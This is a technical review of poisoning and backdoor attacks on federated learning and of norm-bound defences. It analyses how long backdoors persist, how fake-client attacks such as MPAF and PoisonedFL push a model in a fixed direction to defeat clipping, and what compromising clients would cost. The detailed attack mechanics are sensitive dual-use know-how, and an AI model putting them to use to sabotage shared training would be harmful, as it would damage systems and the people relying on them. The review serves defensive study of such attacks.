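Lycklama and colleagues tested how long backdoors last by letting an attacker plant one in a single round, with no norm bound, and then leave. Honest training removed the common backdoor almost completely within a few rounds. The rare backdoor on digits stayed in the model for at least 200 rounds, and the false labels for random noise also lasted many rounds. They conclude that a backdoor lasts longer the further its targets are from the honest clients' data.

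A simple calculation, which none of these papers makes, shows why persistence matters so much under a norm bound. Let $z$ be the strength of the backdoor in the model. Suppose that the attacker adds an amount $a$ in every round, while honest training removes a fraction $k$ of what is there:

$$z_{\text{new}}=(1-k)\,z_{\text{old}}+a .$$

Under continuous attack, a backdoor's strength levels off at $a/k$, where $a$ is the strength the attacker adds each round and $k$ is the fraction honest clients remove each round. If honest clients halve a common backdoor every round, a continuous attacker cannot exceed $2a$, and only 3% of the backdoor remains five rounds after the attack stops. If a rare backdoor takes 200 rounds to lose half its strength, $k$ is about 0.35%, and the same attacker reaches $66a$ after 75 rounds and would eventually approach $289a$. The norm bound limits $a$ but does not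 affect $k$, which depends on the honest clients' data.

The assumed rates are only rough. They imply that the attacker would need a bound about 33 times as loose to make the common backdoor as strong as the rare one is after 75 rounds, but in the experiments, common backdoors succeeded once the bound was ten times as loose. The photo results show the same pattern without any assumed rates. The bound allowed both attackers equally large updates over 500 rounds, yet the rare backdoor reached 50% success and the common one stayed below 10%.

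The trigger test fits this explanation but does not prove it, because a pixel pattern both makes an input rare and gives the model a simple, distinctive feature to learn. The backdoor may have succeeded because it was easier to learn, even if honest clients' updates opposed it just as strongly. The much smaller improvement on photos suggests that rarity alone does not determine how well the attack works. A cleaner test would keep the target images fixed and vary how many honest clients hold correctly labeled copies of them.

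Dao and colleagues explain differently why some backdoors last. They argue that rare inputs share general features that ordinary data does not disturb, while a fixed pattern relies on a single memorized association that ordinary training gradually erases. Their results are mixed. Without a defence, the rare-input backdoor on characters stayed above 50% success for 198 rounds after the attack stopped, compared with 48 for the fixed pattern. On photos, the fixed pattern lasted 263 rounds and the rare-input backdoor, which had barely reached 50% to begin with, lasted none.

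### How small a change a backdoor needs

A backdoor also requires less change in the model's behaviour than an untargeted attack. The 310 target images in the digit task make up 0.09% of the 341,873 training images. If the model misclassified all of them and nothing else, its accuracy on similar data would fall by less than 0.1 percentage points. Lycklama and colleagues consider an untargeted attack's impact negligible unless it causes more than 60 times as many errors.

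Wang and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect that a small change to the weights can be enough for a backdoor, although causing fewer errors does not always require a smaller change. In their first theorem, they show that, under mild conditions, a model vulnerable to adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to make the model answer wrongly) is also vulnerable to backdoors. The backdoor needs a weight change of at most a constant times the size of the alteration, where the constant depends on the model and the data.

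A sketch with a single input shows how this works. Suppose that the first layer of the network multiplies the input $x$ by a matrix $W$, and that adding a small vector $\varepsilon$ to $x$ would change the model's answer. The attacker wants the same wrong answer without altering the input, so it looks for a change $D$ to the matrix such that $(W+D)x=W(x+\varepsilon)$. The smallest such change is

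$$D=\frac{(W\varepsilon)\,x^{\top}}{\lVert x\rVert_2^2},\qquad\text{with norm}\qquad \lVert D\rVert_2=\frac{\lVert W\varepsilon\rVert_2}{\lVert x\rVert_2}.$$

If the input perturbation $\varepsilon$ is 2% as long as the input $x$, the norm of the weight change $D$ is at most 2% of the norm of the layer's weights $W$. With this change, the rest of the network receives exactly what it would have received from the altered input, so it gives the same wrong answer.

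The formula also shows why unusual targets are convenient for the attacker. For another input $x'$, the change shifts the layer's output by $W\varepsilon$ times $(x\cdot x')/\lVert x\rVert_2^2$. This factor is zero when $x'$ is at right angles to $x$, so the output stays the same, and near one when $x'$ closely resembles $x$, so the model makes nearly the same mistake on both. A backdoor on a common input therefore tends to cause errors on honest clients' data, which their training can then correct. Real images are never quite at right angles to one another, so even a backdoor on a rare input has some side effects.

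The theorem puts an upper limit on the change a backdoor needs, but it does not show that general damage needs a larger one. The adaptive attack in *SLVR* moved every weight by a small amount, which suggests that small changes across all the weights can also cause general damage. The evidence is therefore stronger that the gap comes from the resistance of honest clients than from the size of the change needed.

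### Cancelling the honest updates

We can compare the resistance to untargeted and targeted attacks with some arithmetic, which again comes from none of the papers. In the earlier calculation for untargeted attacks, one attacker among 30 clients needs a multiplier between about 5 and 29 to cancel a round's progress, depending on how closely the honest updates agree.

The onset that Lycklama and colleagues observed, between $r$ = 15 and 30, is fairly high for clients who each have the handwriting of a different person. Even for an attacker to need $r$ = 15, the honest updates must agree quite well, with an average cosine of about 0.24 between pairs of them. (The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.)

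Such agreement is plausible while the model still has a lot to learn. Another possibility is that PGA's update does not point directly opposite the honest sum, so part of it is wasted. The calculation also assumes that damage starts once the attack cancels a round's progress, but a model that stops improving does not necessarily lose six points of accuracy.

For a backdoor, only the part of each honest update that points against the backdoor matters. Let $s$ be the length of this part, averaged over the honest clients, as a fraction of the median norm. An attacker whose whole update points towards the backdoor makes progress if

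$$r>29\,s .$$

With $r$ = 1.5, the attacker makes progress as long as $s$ is below about 5%. The attacker needs $r$ = 2.9 if honest updates point 10% against the backdoor, and $r$ = 8.7 if they point 30% against it. For a rare target, $s$ should be close to zero, so the attacker can make some progress each round even under a very tight bound. Tightening the bound from $r$ = 1.5 to 0.75 would then roughly double the number of rounds the attacker needs, provided that honest updates keep their full length. Since a bound of 0.75 median norms would also shorten most honest updates, it would probably slow the attacker by less than that.

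### What a still tighter bound would cost

A server cannot easily stop targeted attacks by tightening the bound further, because honest clients sometimes have rare data too. A hospital with unusual patients or a phone user with uncommon handwriting needs the model to learn from a few examples that nobody else has. Lycklama and colleagues argue that a norm bound cannot stop attacks on rare inputs without also preventing the model from learning such examples. The server cannot determine from an update's length whether the unusual labels used to compute it are correct.

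Defences that filter out suspicious clients face a similar problem. Wang and colleagues found that attempts to remove attackers who had rare data also removed honest clients with diverse data. They see this as a conflict between robustness and fairness, because the people who lose influence on the model may belong to groups already underrepresented in the data.

Fenaux and colleagues propose combining a norm bound with fine-tuning the finished model on clean data. The norm bound limits hostile updates that lie far from the honest ones, and fine-tuning can remove backdoors that changed the model only slightly. In their tests, the server fine-tuned the model on 2,000 clean photos, about 4% of the training data. With a norm bound alone, one hostile client among 20 was enough to plant the backdoor. With both measures it took four, and the backdoor then worked 67.9% of the time. However, the server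 needs its own clean data for fine-tuning, and many federated systems exist because it has none.

### How firm the gap is

Lycklama and colleagues say only that their results suggest strong untargeted attacks are easier to prevent with a norm bound than targeted ones. They compared the attacks on two image tasks.

The two kinds of attack also have different measures of success, which can't be converted into each other. The measure for an untargeted attack is the loss of accuracy on all test images, and for a backdoor it is the share of the attacker's chosen images that the model gets wrong. If the cutoff were a loss of one point instead of six, the untargeted threshold would probably fall, but the backdoor threshold would not change. The figures for green cars are also fragile, because they come from three photos that the researchers altered slightly to make 200 versions of each.

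A more serious problem is that the attacks were not equally sophisticated. Anticipate simulates several rounds of honest training before it chooses an update, and Neurotoxin avoids the weights that honest clients are likely to overwrite. PGA ignores the other clients. Part of the gap may therefore reflect how much effort researchers have put into each kind of attack. An untargeted attack that accounted for the honest clients' corrections might work at a lower bound.

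*SLVR* provides some evidence for this. Ten coordinated attackers among 100 clients reduced a photo model's accuracy to near that of guessing under a median-based bound, although they made up a larger share of clients than in the tests described here. Attacks that push in the same direction every round, such as the one by Xie, Fang and Gong, exploit the same weakness as rare backdoors, because small pushes can add up when they do not cancel out.

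Better attacks could also lower the threshold for common backdoors. Sun and colleagues noted in 2019 that projecting and scaling might not be the best attack under a norm bound, and that an attacker who expects to participate in several rounds might do better by planning ahead. Anticipate, which does plan ahead, still failed against common targets at $r$ = 1.5. For those targets, the order of the two thresholds could change as untargeted attacks improve. For rare targets, a stronger untargeted attack could narrow the gap only by also succeeding at tight bounds, which would be worse for the server.

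## How the share of compromised clients changes the result

Lycklama and colleagues held the number of attackers fixed and varied the norm bound. In the study that introduced PGA, Shejwalkar and colleagues instead fixed the norm bound and raised the attacker's share of the client population, ρ, from 0.01% to 10%. They concluded that a norm bound is enough to protect large deployments against untargeted attacks, because real attackers cannot control many clients.

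### The experiments

The study simulated cross-device training on three tasks.

| | Handwritten characters (FEMNIST) | Photos (CIFAR-10) | Shopping records (Purchase) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolled clients | 34,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Clients selected per round | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Rounds | 500 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Training examples per client | about 20 | 50 | about 37 |
| Classes | 62 | 10 | 100 |
| Accuracy without an attack | 82.4% | 86.6% | 81.2% |

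The character data come from only 3,400 writers. The researchers divided each writer's images into ten uneven parts to bring the number of clients closer to that of a real deployment.

They compared plain averaging with three defences: a norm bound with clipping, Multi-Krum, and the trimmed mean, which discards the largest and smallest values of each weight and averages the rest. They ran PGA, the three earlier model-poisoning attacks that choose a direction from the honest updates, and two kinds of label flipping against each rule. The simpler kind of label flipping replaces labels by a fixed rule, while the other trains a substitute model and gives each example the label to which that model assigns the lowest probability. To make label flipping as strong as possible, they let a hostile client train on up to 50,000 mislabeled examples, a thousand times what an honest client holds.

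The paper does not give the value of the norm bound. On photos, training with the bound reached the same 86.6% as plain averaging, so the bound was loose enough not to hurt honest clients. But without its value and the usual length of honest updates, nobody can convert it into a multiplier $r$ to compare these results with the thresholds of Lycklama and colleagues.

### Results under the norm bound

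When at most 1% of clients were compromised (ρ ≤ 1%), every attack reduced accuracy by less than 1 percentage point under the norm bound on all three tasks. The paper's introduction limits this claim to "most of the settings". At ρ = 10%, the attacks became effective.

The more elaborate defences did no better at these shares. At ρ = 10%, the trimmed mean lost more accuracy than the norm bound on characters and about as much on photos, although in theory it withstands up to 25% hostile clients. Multi-Krum also has to compare every pair of updates, about 12.5 million comparisons in a round with 5,000 clients, while a norm bound requires 5,000 length measurements. Shejwalkar and colleagues therefore question whether large deployments need anything more complicated than a norm bound.

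One of their tests is less favourable to the norm bound. They ran the strongest model-poisoning attack on each defence for 5,000 rounds with ρ at 0.1%. The attack did not harm Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, and accuracy rose under both, but under the norm bound it fell by just under 5 points at most. The same share of compromised clients had lowered accuracy by less than 1 point in runs of normal length, so small amounts of damage may accumulate.

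The clients' learning rate might explain part of this. On the character task, the rate shrank by 0.5% every round, so by round 500 clients were training at 8% of the initial rate. If honest updates shrank in proportion while the bound stayed fixed, the attacker's relative strength grew about twelvefold during an ordinary run. The study's best-accuracy measure would not reflect damage that appeared only near the end.

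### How often an attacker takes part

If the server selects $n$ clients at random from a large population, the probability that at least one is hostile is

$$P=1-(1-\rho)^n .$$

With $n$ = 50 and ρ = 0.1%, the formula gives about one round in 20, as stated earlier. The table applies the formula to the character task and also includes the digit task from Lycklama and colleagues, which has one hostile client per round.

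| Set-up | Share of clients, averaged over rounds | Rounds with an attacker, out of 500 | Hostile updates in 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters, ρ = 0.01% | 0.01% | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |
| Characters, ρ = 0.1% | 0.1% | 24 | 25 |
| Characters, ρ = 1% | 1% | 197 | 250 |
| Lycklama and colleagues, digits | 3.3% | 500 | 500 |
| Characters, ρ = 10% | 10% | 497 | 2,500 |

The two studies are easier to reconcile when compared by their share of compromised clients. Lycklama and colleagues tested a share of about 3.3%, which falls between the share that did almost no harm in the other study (ρ = 0.1%) and the one that did visible harm (ρ = 10%). *SLVR*, in which coordinated attackers nearly destroyed a photo model, also had 10% compromised clients.

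We can learn little about the norm bound itself from the results at ρ = 0.1%, because at that share the bound only has to stop a single update from wrecking the model. Even if every attacked round undid the progress of one clean round, training with 5% of rounds attacked would still advance at 90% of its normal speed, so 500 rounds would achieve what 450 clean ones do.

The results at ρ = 1% are more informative. Attackers then take part in 39% of the rounds on the character task. If each of these rounds undid a clean one, 500 rounds would achieve only as much as 105 clean ones. The measured drop in accuracy was below 1 point. The bound must therefore have let most attacked rounds still improve the model, unless the model is already close to its best accuracy after about 100 rounds.

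Shejwalkar and colleagues also varied the number of clients per round, with ρ fixed at 1%, and saw no noticeable effect under the norm bound. This is expected because a server that selects twice as many clients picks twice as many attackers on average, but each has half the weight. The result also supports treating a fixed α as equivalent to the ρ needed to maintain it. Plain averaging behaves differently because larger rounds are more likely to include an unbounded hostile update.

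In the photo experiments with ρ = 1%, PGA did less damage under the norm bound when each honest client held more images. The researchers attribute this to the extra data improving the honest updates but not the hostile ones.

### Inconsistent figures for plain averaging

The same paper makes the more surprising claim that large deployments are robust even with plain averaging, but its supporting figures are inconsistent. According to the introduction, model poisoning at ρ = 0.01% lowered accuracy on characters from 83.4% to 73.4%, a loss of 10 points. The results section gives a loss of about 2 points from a starting accuracy of 82.3%. Shejwalkar and colleagues kept both figures in the manuscript accepted for the 2022 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy.

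The figures for label flipping at ρ = 0.1% are also inconsistent. The introduction gives the loss on characters as 2 points, but the results section gives about 5, with each hostile client training on 20,000 examples. A later passage describes the impact as negligible for poisoned datasets of that size and for shares of compromised clients up to 1%.

Chance could account for the gap between 2 and 10 points. At ρ = 0.01%, the attacker holds three or four of the 34,000 clients, and the server selects one of them two or three times in 500 rounds. According to the paper, a single selection lets the attacker destroy the model and prevents any further learning. A run's best accuracy then depends on how far training has got when the server first selects a compromised client. In half of all runs, this would happen before about round 150. A run might lose 10 points or more if it happens in round 30,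 and almost nothing if it happens in round 300.

This also weakens the claim that plain averaging is robust at ρ = 0.01%. If selecting a compromised client once is enough to ruin the model, about nine runs in ten would end that way. Plain averaging looks robust only because the study measures the best accuracy reached during each run.

A 0.01% share is also less than one client in both tasks, at a tenth of a client out of 1,000 for photos and half a client out of 5,000 for shopping records. The paper reports losses at this share (3.7 points on photos and 9 on shopping records) without explaining how it simulated a fraction of a client. The researchers may have rounded up to one client, in which case the true share on photos was 0.1%, ten times the stated one. Or they may have made each selected client hostile with a probability of 0.01%, which would imitate a larger population. On photos,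 the attacker would take part in about 25 of the 1,000 rounds if they rounded up, and in two or three if they used a probability.

Neither problem affects the main result for norm bounds. That result extends to 1% of clients being compromised (ρ = 1%), which is 340 clients in the character dataset, 10 in the photo dataset and 50 in the shopping-record dataset.

### How many clients can an attacker control?

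Earlier attack papers assumed that up to 25% of clients were hostile, and defence papers assumed up to 50%. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that Google's Gboard keyboard has about a billion installations, so 25% would be 250 million phones. They consider 0.01% a realistic upper limit for model poisoning and 0.1% for data poisoning.

Their main argument is about cost. An attacker could buy phones for about $25 each and remove their security restrictions, rent access to a network of infected devices, or build one by compromising a popular app. The attacker would then have to avoid malware scanners and pay engineers to keep up with changes in the training software. Anyone with that much control over other people's phones could make more money from stolen passwords, bank fraud or ransomware. An insider at the app's developer who could reach at least 10% of the clients could probably also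 take over the server, and would then have no need to poison individual updates.

These costs depend heavily on the size of the system. At $25 per phone, compromising 0.01% of a billion clients costs $2.5 million, and 1% costs $250 million. In a system with 5,000 clients, 1% is 50 phones, or $1,250, and 10% costs $12,500. The researchers also count systems with a few thousand clients as cross-device. In systems of that size, the price of phones hardly rules out the 10% share at which the researchers' own attacks became effective, although the attacker would still have to pay for engineers.

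In fake-client attacks such as MPAF, the attacker enrols new clients that exist only in software, instead of compromising genuine devices. The attacker could run many phone emulators on ordinary computers, which would make each additional client very cheap. An emulated client has no real user and may have no useful data, but some attacks do not need any. The attack by Xie and colleagues, for example, requires no knowledge about the genuine clients.

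Shejwalkar and colleagues anticipate this objection. They assume that a production system uses attestation, a check in which the phone's operating system confirms that the device is genuine and unmodified. They argue that if an attacker can still operate millions of fake accounts, the provider should fix its attestation before deploying federated learning.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about how well servers can exclude fake clients. The cost argument is convincing for a keyboard app that admits only attested phones, but weak for a project that lets anyone enrol. The study did not measure how many emulators a real deployment would admit, and an operator who cannot estimate that number should not rely on results for ρ = 0.1%.

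Cross-silo training is a separate case because every organisation takes part in every round. One compromised hospital among 30 gives the attacker an α of 3.3% throughout, the same share as in the digit experiment of Lycklama and colleagues. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning impractical here too, because the attacker would have to break into a professionally maintained system and stay there, or a member would have to break its contract and risk prosecution. These obstacles make an attack less likely but would not reduce the damage if one happened. The defence cannot rely on the compromised share being small in this setting, so the safety of the model depends on the norm bound.

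### What later evaluations add

Khan and colleagues examined how 50 defence papers tested their methods. About 30% relied on the simple MNIST digits, about half used data divided evenly among clients, and about 40% used only simple attacks such as random noise or label flipping. These choices can make a defence look stronger than it is.

They then retested three defences to measure the effect. Norm bounding was not among them, but their results for the trimmed mean show how much the task matters. With 20% hostile clients, the attack of Fang and colleagues lowered accuracy by less than 1 point on digits and by up to 50 points on photos. On pictures of clothing, accuracy under that attack fell from 80% to 59% as they divided the data more unevenly, and a stronger attack brought it down to 51%. Uneven data should also weaken a norm bound, because it shortens the average of the honest updates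 but not the hostile updates.

The number of training rounds also matters. Khan and colleagues cite an earlier digit experiment in which clients sent the gradient of a single batch. Training took 2,000 rounds, and the attack lowered accuracy from 96% to 81%. When they let clients train for longer before sending each update, the model reached 98% accuracy in 50 rounds. The attackers had fewer rounds in which to act, and they lowered accuracy only to 96%.

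At the largest scale, they trained a language model on Stack Overflow posts, with about 300,000 clients. Small shares of compromised clients did not affect plain averaging, though the paper puts the limit at 5% in one sentence and 2% in another. A single unbounded update can destroy a model, so plain averaging probably held up because the attack was built for defences such as the trimmed mean and kept its updates at a plausible size. If so, the experiment shows roughly what an attacker limited to updates of ordinary length can do. That is mild, indirect support for norm bounds in large populations, but not evidence that plain averaging is safe.

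The benchmark of Zhang and colleagues tests clipping directly, with all clients taking part in every round. The table gives the average accuracy under eight model-poisoning attacks, with both evenly and unevenly distributed data.

| Rule in the benchmark of Zhang and colleagues | Digits | Photos |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 62.4% | 57.2% |
| Norm clipping | 77.9% | 65.4% |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2% | 64.6% |
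| Trimmed mean | 59.1% | 61.8% |
| Median of each weight | 72.5% | 68.8% |
| DnC | 83.3% | 69.8% |
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 72.0% |
| No attack, average of all rules | 95.1% | 71.2% |

Clipping ranked third among the 17 defences on digits and seventh on photos. It beat Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean on both tasks, which agrees with the earlier finding that these rules offer no clear advantage even though they require more computation. DnC and FLTrust did better than clipping on both tasks. DnC removes updates that stand out along the direction in which the updates vary most, and FLTrust compares each update with one that the server computes on its own clean data.

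Uneven data accounts for much of the damage that clipping failed to prevent on digits. When clients sent single-batch gradients, clipping kept accuracy at 82.6% with even data but only 61.8% with uneven data. Without an attack, uneven data lowered the average accuracy across all rules by just 3 points. On photos, uneven data made little difference to how well clipping worked.

These averages probably understate the damage a determined attacker could do under a norm bound, because the eight attacks do not include PGA and none of them rescales its update to the clipping threshold. In a separate test on digits, Zhang and colleagues raised the share of compromised clients from 10% to 48%, and accuracy under sign flipping, averaged over four defences, fell by about 35 points. Norm clipping was not one of the four, so the benchmark does not show how well clipping works as the share grows.

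Work from 2026 has not filled this gap. *XFED* tests its attack against a defence that both clips and clusters updates, so its results don't isolate the effect of clipping. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026) includes averaging with a fixed bound of 3 among its baselines, but adds random noise for privacy. Five of its 20 clients are hostile, which would mean five colluding institutions in its banking and healthcare setting. Each hostile client reverses its honest update and doubles it.

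Clipping can do little when such a share of clients is compromised. Suppose all 20 clients would send the same update $u$ if they were honest, but five are attackers and each sends $-2u$. The 15 honest clients contribute $15u$ and the attackers $-10u$, so the average is $u/4$ and training runs at a quarter of its normal speed. If clipping cuts the hostile updates to the length of the honest ones, the attackers contribute $-5u$ and the average rises to $u/2$. A bound of 3 achieves this only if honest updates have a norm of at least 3, and it has no effect on the attack if their norm is below 1.5. In that case, an attacker who knew the bound could also lengthen the hostile updates to 3. If honest updates had a norm of 1, five such attackers would cancel the honest clients' progress.

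## Attacks that push the same way in every round

A norm bound limits the size of an update in each round but not the total over many rounds. PGA computes a new direction from the current model in every round, and most other untargeted attacks base theirs on the latest honest updates, so successive pushes can point in different directions. Two later attacks, MPAF and PoisonedFL, push in every round toward a goal chosen before training starts. PoisonedFL reduced the accuracy of several models to that of random guessing under a norm bound about as tight as honest training allows.

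### How small pushes add up

Suppose the attacker controls a share α of every round, and all hostile updates in a round are the same vector of length $B$. Together they add a vector of length $\alpha B$ to the average. (The limit of $2\alpha B$ is larger because it also counts the honest updates that the hostile ones displace.) If $p_t$ is the hostile contribution in round $t$, the squared length of the total after $T$ rounds is

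$$\lVert p_1+\dots+p_T\rVert_2^2=\sum_t\lVert p_t\rVert_2^2+2\sum_{s<t}p_s\cdot p_t .$$

The first sum is always $T\alpha^2B^2$. The second depends on how closely the pushes from different rounds align. If all pushes point the same way, the total has length $T\alpha B$. If they are unrelated, they are nearly at right angles in a model with many weights, so the second sum is close to zero and the total has length only about $\sqrt{T}\,\alpha B$.

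With one attacker among 30 clients and a norm bound of $B$ = 1, unrelated pushes add up to about 0.75 over 500 rounds and identical ones to 16.7, which is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{500}$, or about 22. Every update satisfies the bound in both cases.

### How much honest training undoes

These totals assume that nobody pushes back, but honest training reverses part of any displacement that raises the clients' loss.

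The earlier two-weight example shows how much this helps the attacker. The loss is $\tfrac12 w_1^2+2w_2^2$, three honest clients each take one step of gradient descent, and one attacker sends updates of length 1.5, always along $w_1$, the direction in which the loss rises slowly. Each round, the attacker adds 0.375 to the displacement and honest training removes 18.75% of it. The table shows where the model ends up.

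| Push along $w_1$ | Typical distance from the best model | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction every round | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Random direction every round | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Opposite direction every round | 0.21 | 0.02 |

An attacker who pushes in the same direction every round does about ten times as much harm as one who pushes in random directions, and nearly a hundred times as much as one who alternates directions, even though all three send updates of the same length.

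If honest training removes a fraction $k$ of the displacement each round, the displacement from a steady push levels off at $\alpha B/k$, as with backdoors. Halving the bound then halves the final displacement, so a per-round bound also limits the total wherever honest training counteracts the push. Along $w_2$, where the loss rises more steeply, $k$ is 75% and the same attacker can displace the model by at most 0.5.

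These attacks are dangerous in directions where $k$ is close to zero. Large networks have many directions in which a small movement hardly changes the loss, so honest clients' updates do little to reverse it. The displacement can then grow almost as fast as $T\alpha B$ until it is large enough to do damage.

Shejwalkar and colleagues relied on honest training to undo occasional hostile updates. Cao and Gong (2022) object in *MPAF* that this does not help if the server selects a compromised client near the end, when the model has no time left to recover. Their objection concerns plain averaging, where one update can ruin the model. Under a norm bound, a single late update does much less harm, and an attacker who sends hostile updates repeatedly is a more serious problem.

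### MPAF: pulling the model toward a random one

MPAF stands for "model poisoning attack based on fake clients". The fake clients have no training data and know nothing except the global models that the server sends them. Before the attack starts, the attacker picks a base model $w'$ with the same architecture and very low accuracy, for example one with random weights. In round $t$, every fake client sends

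$$x_t=\lambda\,(w'-w_t),$$

where $w_t$ is the current global model and $\lambda$ a large constant, which Cao and Gong set to one million. This vector points from the current model straight to the bad one. Without a bound, the size of the push depends on $\lambda$ and on the distance left to cover. A server that clips it turns it into a push of constant length $B$ toward the same target.

Cao and Gong compared MPAF with two simpler attacks that also need no data. One sends random noise, and the other reverses the global model's latest step. On shopping records with 10% fake clients and trimmed-mean aggregation, MPAF lowered accuracy by 32% and the simpler attacks by at most 4%. They suspected that the simpler attacks moved the model a little in each round, but that these movements cancelled out over time.

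They also tested clipping on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. All 1,000 honest clients and 100 fake clients took part in each of 200 rounds. The server first clipped every update to a norm of at most $M$ and then applied the trimmed mean, discarding as many values from each end as there were fake clients. Without an attack, accuracy was highest, at 85%, with no clipping. Under MPAF, the highest accuracy with any bound was 68%, at an $M$ of about 100.

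A tighter bound reduced the damage but also made the clean model much less accurate, so no bound in the test both preserved accuracy and stopped the attack. Some of that accuracy loss may come from slower training, because the server kept the same learning rate and number of rounds for every bound. Raising the learning rate would have helped the attacker as well.

The bound of 100 isn't comparable with the bounds of 1 to 20 in the experiments of Lycklama and colleagues, because the server here applied only 1% of the aggregated update. The test also does not isolate the effect of clipping. Cao and Gong left out plain averaging because MPAF consistently reduced its accuracy to near that of random guessing, but they do not make clear whether they clipped the updates in those cases. Later tests by Xie and colleagues fill this gap.

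### How earlier attacks cancel themselves

Xie and colleagues measured the cancellation that Cao and Gong suspected. For each hostile update, they recorded the flipping rate, the fraction of entries whose sign differs from the previous round. An entry that flips pushes a weight in opposite directions in consecutive rounds.

They trained a digit classifier on MNIST with a trimmed mean and one fake client for every five honest ones. Under the attack by Fang and colleagues, the flipping rate was about 10% for nearly the first 1,000 rounds, and the model's error rate was high. The flipping rate then rose quickly and stayed above 40% for about the last 1,500 rounds, and the model recovered. Under MPAF, the flipping rate was always above 35%.

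The more often the entries of the malicious update flip sign, the less the attacker's pushes add up. If each entry keeps its size and flips with probability $f$ in each round, independently of earlier flips, the total after $T$ rounds is roughly $\sqrt{T(1-f)/f}$ times as long as a single push.

| Entries that flip each round | Total after 500 rounds, in single pushes |
|---|---|
| 0% | 500 |
| 10% | 67 |
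| 35% | 30 |
| 40% | 27 |
| 50% (unrelated rounds) | 22 |

At 35% or 40%, the attacker does hardly better than with unrelated pushes. Even a rate of 10% wastes most of the possible total.

The recovery under Fang's attack fits this explanation but does not prove it. The attack opposes the direction of honest training, which is fairly steady at first and becomes erratic as the model converges. Convergence could therefore explain both the flipping rate and the model's accuracy.

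The high rate for MPAF is more surprising, since its target, the base model, is fixed. An entry of $w'-w_t$ can change sign only when the global weight crosses the base model's value, so more than a third of the weights must have been crossing their targets in each round. Once a weight has passed its target, MPAF pushes it back.

### PoisonedFL: one random direction for the whole run

PoisonedFL, the attack that Xie and colleagues designed in response, pushes the model in a fixed direction without aiming for a particular end point. Before the first round, the attacker randomly chooses whether to push each weight up or down, with equal probability. All fake clients use the resulting sign pattern $s$ throughout training, and only the sizes of the entries in their updates change.

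The attack relies on an accurate model becoming nearly useless if it moves far enough in a random direction. Xie and colleagues tested six sign patterns against a norm bound on CIFAR-10 photos, and the error rate each time was between 88.9% and 90.0%, close to the 90% expected from random guessing.

A random direction also helps the attacker because, in a model with many weights, it is almost perpendicular to any honest update. Honest updates therefore do not counteract the drift at first, and begin to do so only once it has raised the honest clients' loss.

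The attacker adapts the sizes in two ways, using only the global models:

- To decide which weights to push hardest, the attacker takes the model's last step and subtracts the fake clients' estimated part in it. What remains shows roughly how much honest clients change each weight, and the fake updates imitate those proportions.
- To decide how long the update should be, the attacker multiplies the length of the model's last step by a factor that starts at 8. If the attack seems to have had no effect over the last 50 rounds, the factor shrinks by 30%, but never below 0.5.

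The attacker checks whether the attack is working by counting how many weights have moved in the direction specified by $s$. If the server had filtered out the fake updates, about half would match by chance. The attacker concludes that the attack is working if at least this many matches would occur by chance no more than 1% of the time. For a model with a million weights, just over 50.1% must match, if the weights move independently.

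This adaptation matters for defences that discard suspicious updates. Against a norm bound it is largely unnecessary, because a server that clips never discards anything. When Xie and colleagues replaced the adaptive factor with a constant 100,000, the attack did about as much damage under a norm bound as before. An attacker who faces only clipping can therefore choose $s$ once and send a huge multiple of it in every round. With entries of equal size, the server then clips the update to

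$$x=\frac{B}{\sqrt d}\,s ,$$

where $d$ is the number of weights. The adaptive attack in *SLVR* has the same form, but it takes its signs from the honest updates and recomputes them as training proceeds. The PoisonedFL attacker needs no data, no honest updates and no knowledge of $B$.

### Results under a norm bound

The main experiments had 1,200 honest clients and 240 fake ones, so fake clients made up 16.7% of the population (ρ). The server selected 10% of all clients at random in each round, or about 120 honest and 24 fake clients. Training lasted 6,000 rounds on digits and clothing and 10,000 on photos.

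The server clipped every update to the average norm of that round's honest updates. If the mean and median norms are similar, this corresponds to a multiplier of about 1, compared with the 1.5 that Lycklama and colleagues chose. The bound is also more favourable than one set by a real server, which doesn't know which updates are honest.

The table shows the percentage of test inputs that the final model got wrong. The last column gives the result for the most damaging of five older attacks that take their direction from honest updates.

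| Dataset in Xie and colleagues, with a norm bound | No attack | PoisonedFL | MPAF | Best older attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 2.33 | 90.26 | 31.02 | 6.87 |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 15.57 | 86.33 | 43.67 | 30.31 |
| Shopping records (Purchase) | 8.26 | 70.72 | 26.02 | 20.80 |
| Photos (CIFAR-10) | 34.99 | 90.02 | 90.02 | 62.90 |
| Handwritten characters (FEMNIST) | 26.17 | 95.54 | 87.31 | 95.54 |

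PoisonedFL made the digit and photo models no more accurate than random guessing. On digits, every older attack except MPAF left the error below 7%, even though Xie and colleagues let those attackers see every honest client's update. But on characters, an optimized version of Fang's attack did as much damage as PoisonedFL, so an attack can defeat a norm bound at this share without pushing in a fixed direction.

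The clearest evidence that consistency matters comes from a simpler attack in the same experiments, in which fake clients send huge random vectors. Like PoisonedFL's updates, these vectors point in random directions and, after clipping, are as long as the bound allows. Yet the error on digits was only 2.67%, compared with 2.33% without an attack.

If each fake client draws its own random vector every round, about 144,000 unrelated updates enter the digit model over 6,000 rounds. Their sum is only about 380 times as long as one update, while 144,000 identical updates would sum to 144,000 times that length. This comparison does not separate the effect of clients agreeing within a round from the effect of their agreeing across rounds. A test in which all fake clients share one random vector but replace it every round would separate the two.

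Measurements on the shopping task also support this explanation. More than 90% of the weights ended up displaced in the direction given by $s$, and the model's total movement was far larger than under the older attacks.

PoisonedFL also raised the error on digits to between 75% and 90% under the study's seven other defences, so norm bounding was not unusually weak. But FLAME, which groups similar updates and removes suspicious groups, kept the error on shopping records at 28%, compared with 71% for the norm bound.

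### How few fake clients are enough

Xie and colleagues then varied the number of fake clients on the photo task from 1% to 20% of the number of honest ones. The error rose as fake clients were added, and at 5% PoisonedFL had already reduced accuracy to near guessing against the norm bound and every other defence except Multi-Krum and FLAME. No older attack did as well even at 20%, except MPAF against the norm bound.

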